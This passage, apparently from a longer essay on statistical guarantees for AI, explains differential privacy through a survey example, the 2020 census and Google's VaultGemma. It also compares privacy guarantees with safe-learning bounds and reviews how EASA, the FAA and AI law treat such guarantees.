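Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say yes for heads or no for tails. A tax evader then says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. If the interviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular person has evaded tax, a yes raises that estimate only to 56%.

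The survey can still estimate the share of people who have evaded tax. If 40% say yes, about 30% have evaded it, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40. But the margin of error at 95% confidence rises from 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the survey would need about 4.6 times as many people to bring it back to 0.9.

In general, a randomised procedure has ε-differential privacy if, for any two data sets that differ in one record and any set of possible outputs:

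Pr( output in the set, first data ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( output in the set, second data )

In the survey, a yes is at most three times as likely from one person as from another, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds about one record by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Many applications use a slightly weaker version that adds a tiny allowance to the right-hand side. This allowance is also written δ, but it is not the failure probability of a safety test.

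### The census, telemetry and VaultGemma

Federal law forbids the US Census Bureau from publishing data that identify a person. After its researchers showed they could reconstruct individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census, the bureau added noise to the 2020 counts. It set a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts. State populations stayed exact, but counts for single blocks became unreliable, so the bureau advises users to combine blocks.

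Companies use the method to collect statistics from customers' devices. Google built a version of the coin-toss survey into its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple later adopted differential privacy to learn, for example, which emoji people use.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method. At each update, the software computes the change that each 1,024-token sequence in the batch would make to the model, shrinks any change above a set size, adds the changes together and adds random noise. By a rough calculation, the total noise is about 19,000 times the most that one sequence can contribute. That much noise would overwhelm the combined changes from 1,000 sequences, so Google used batches of about 518,000.

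The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. If an attacker thought there was a 1% chance that a particular sequence was in the training data, studying the model could raise that estimate to about 7%. The researchers also prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised text, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some.

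The cost was large:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe.

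VaultGemma's developers took more care to meet the conditions of their proof than TRPO's and CPO's developers did. The privacy calculation assumes that each batch is drawn by a particular kind of random sampling, so they rebuilt the data pipeline to sample that way. Padding made up less than 2% of each batch.

These cases show that a large loss of quality does not always prevent adoption, but they also suggest that the loss matters. A national count can remain useful with a lot of added noise, whereas a language model trained with differential privacy loses much of its ability, and Google did not train Gemma 3 that way.

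### Large values of epsilon

Critics object that organisations can call a system differentially private while choosing an ε so large that it guarantees little privacy. The Census Bureau's ε of 19.61 could in theory multiply an observer's odds by about 330 million, enough to turn a one-in-a-million suspicion into near certainty. The bureau's earlier test releases used smaller values, including 4.5. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues examined Apple's desktop software and found that it allowed a total ε of up to 16 per day, although each report had an ε of only 1 or 2.

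Defenders reply that ε describes the worst case and that a real attacker would usually learn far less. This is reasonable, but the protection then depends on a judgement about attackers rather than on the theorem. Researchers similarly relied on good results instead of a guarantee when they tuned the delta of a policy improvement algorithm to 0.9.

A guarantee with a small ε can still protect less than people expect. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence, and Sinha and colleagues note that it treats repeated sequences as separate. Their training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. If each copy fits in one sequence, the standard rule raises ε from 2 to 14, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of 1.2 million. The theorem gives practically no protection to a telephone number that appears on hundreds of websites.

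### Why this guarantee is easier to keep

| | Differential privacy | Guaranteed safe learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the probability | Noise that the designer adds | Chance in which data the user happened to collect |
| Assumptions about the data | None | Usually i.i.d. examples from the conditions met in use |
| Repeated use | Values of ε add up, even on the same data | Failure probabilities add up, and reusing test data can break the proof |
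| Too little data | A noisier answer | No Solution Found, or a vacuous bound |
| After release | Holds whatever anyone does with the output | Stops applying if conditions change |

Most of these differences have one cause. Differential privacy is a property of a procedure that the designer controls completely, so the proof can hold for any data. Whether an insulin dose harms a patient depends on the patient, so a proof about harm has to assume something about patients, whatever algorithm is used.

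The fourth row probably matters commercially. A product manager who adopts differential privacy always gets a working product, though it may be less accurate, while one who adopts a Seldonian algorithm may get nothing after months of work.

Guarantees are also in more demand for privacy than for learning. The law requires the Census Bureau to protect confidentiality, though it does not mention ε or require a proof. The bureau's older methods had failed against a known attack, and testing could not provide enough assurance, because a method that withstands today's attacks may not protect the same published tables from a better attack ten years later. Privacy laws and bad publicity after data leaks probably had a similar effect on companies, although this is an inference. Someone who wants to know a classifier's error rate can measure it on new examples, which is easier than obtaining a guarantee.

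### Europe's aviation regulator asks for a bound

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked for a statistical guarantee about machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper on the subject, from March 2024. Objective LM-04 states, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." The applicant is the company seeking approval for a system. As in PAC theory, the gap between training error and operational error must be below a tolerance with probability above 1 − δ.

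Under another objective, LM-14, the applicant should verify the bound on test data. EASA leaves applicants to define acceptable levels of the tolerance and δ for their own use.

The paper gives a bound based on the VC dimension as an example. For a tolerance of one percentage point, that bound requires about 124,000 training examples per unit of VC dimension, so a network with a VC dimension of 10,000, which is small, would need 1.2 billion. With Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test examples give a margin of one point at 95% confidence for any fixed model.

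EASA acknowledges that bounds for neural networks are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data. Until better bounds appear, it lets applicants derive one from a large test set instead, so LM-04 does not require PAC-Bayes or any other training-set bound. Checking a test-set bound on the same test set under LM-14 adds nothing, so a meaningful check would need fresh data.

The agency also commissioned a research project, MLEAP, on how to meet its objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU. Its members were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells tools for checking AI. They computed bounds for three aviation systems: speech recognition for air traffic control, damage detection on aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

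*MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports that the methods gave precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. It recommends adding other evidence, such as simulations, statistical tests and conformal prediction. It also asks how a system should handle the errors of a model that is 95% accurate. In a July presentation, EASA (2024) was less positive, concluding that the methods tried on simple test problems did not provide satisfactory bounds and that generalisation remained a challenge.

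### What applicants submit

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the helicopter and avionics engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that to meet LM-04, applicants typically combine extensive testing on varied data with theoretical analysis, such as measures of a model's complexity. EASA can apply its guidance to a particular product through a special condition, a requirement for features that existing rules do not cover. It issued one in 2022, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

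The agency has also limited the risk by restricting what companies may submit. It initially excludes machine learning from components at the two highest criticality levels, where a failure could contribute to a crash or serious injuries. It also excludes systems that keep learning in operation, and its 2024 guidance did not fully cover reinforcement learning. High-confidence policy improvement would therefore have had no clear route to approval, even with a perfect proof.

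Test results alone could hardly support the highest levels, because showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual products. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network was chosen because the pilot makes the decision and an error would have minor consequences. Collins submitted the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for a model's expected error and for the statistical confidence in its output. This is closer to a statistical guarantee than a general request for testing is, but Bezzecchi and colleagues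 report no required failure probability.

Europe's rules were still in preparation during 2026. EASA had proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. For a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA suggested questions that regulators could put to applicants. These include how applicants verify that a model generalises, but do not include a request for a δ.

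In aviation, then, a powerful regulator wanted a guarantee, but weak bounds limited what it could demand. Its interest still led to funding for bounds on realistic aviation systems that might otherwise have gone untested.

### What AI law requires

EASA's proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were postponed and are now due to apply from December 2027. Article 9 requires providers to test such systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance to suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions for use.

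A provider could meet these requirements with a statistical guarantee, such as 95% confidence that a medical classifier misses at most 2% of tumours in a specified population. But the Act sets neither figure, and the two articles do not require a confidence bound around a measured error rate. A provider that sets a threshold of 2% and measures 1.9% on a small test set could also say that it passed, although its evidence is much weaker than a proven bound of 2%.

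California's 2025 law on frontier AI is even less specific about numbers. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but not to state how likely a failure is.

The census case suggests that a law could encourage guarantees without naming a formula, if it imposed a strict duty that ordinary evidence could not satisfy. Ordinary evidence is mostly enough to satisfy current AI law. This is a plausible reason companies have not adopted more guarantees, but there is no public record of a company considering one and rejecting it because the law did not require it.

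### Funding, software and careers

Companies have funded research on guarantees. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 on six topics, including safe reinforcement learning. Canadian public bodies supported the review together with Thales, Bell, CAE and Bombardier. The review found that no certification method for machine learning yet existed, that researchers used too narrow a range of data sets and models, and that universities and industry needed closer links. Adobe's gift to the Seldonian project is another example of a company paying for research without any public sign that it used the result.

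Long-term maintenance is more revealing, because a company that relies on software has a reason to keep it working. DeepMind released the JAX-Privacy library in 2022, and Google was still developing it when *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced version 1.0. Google used the library's components to train VaultGemma. By contrast, OpenAI archived Safety Gym, and no company is known to depend on the Seldonian Toolkit. The comparison is imperfect, since a company may maintain safety software privately.

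Benchmarks probably discourage guarantees too. In the table of VaultGemma's scores, the privacy guarantee appears only as lower accuracy, so ranking the models by score would put VaultGemma near the bottom. A Seldonian algorithm that often returns No Solution Found would rank just as poorly by average return. Safety Gym reported a measure of unsafe behavior alongside return, but its averages over three training runs could not show how often a method would produce an unsafe policy.

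The careers of a few leading researchers fit the same pattern. Schulman and Achiam developed trust-region and constrained methods at Berkeley and then worked at OpenAI, where PPO became a standard tool and the constrained algorithms remained research code. Thomas worked at Carnegie Mellon University after his doctorate, then returned to the University of Massachusetts as a professor and continued to work on Seldonian methods. Companies were evidently willing to hire people who could prove such theorems. They may have valued these researchers more for building systems that perform well than for the proofs, but this is only an inference, and three careers are too few to test it.
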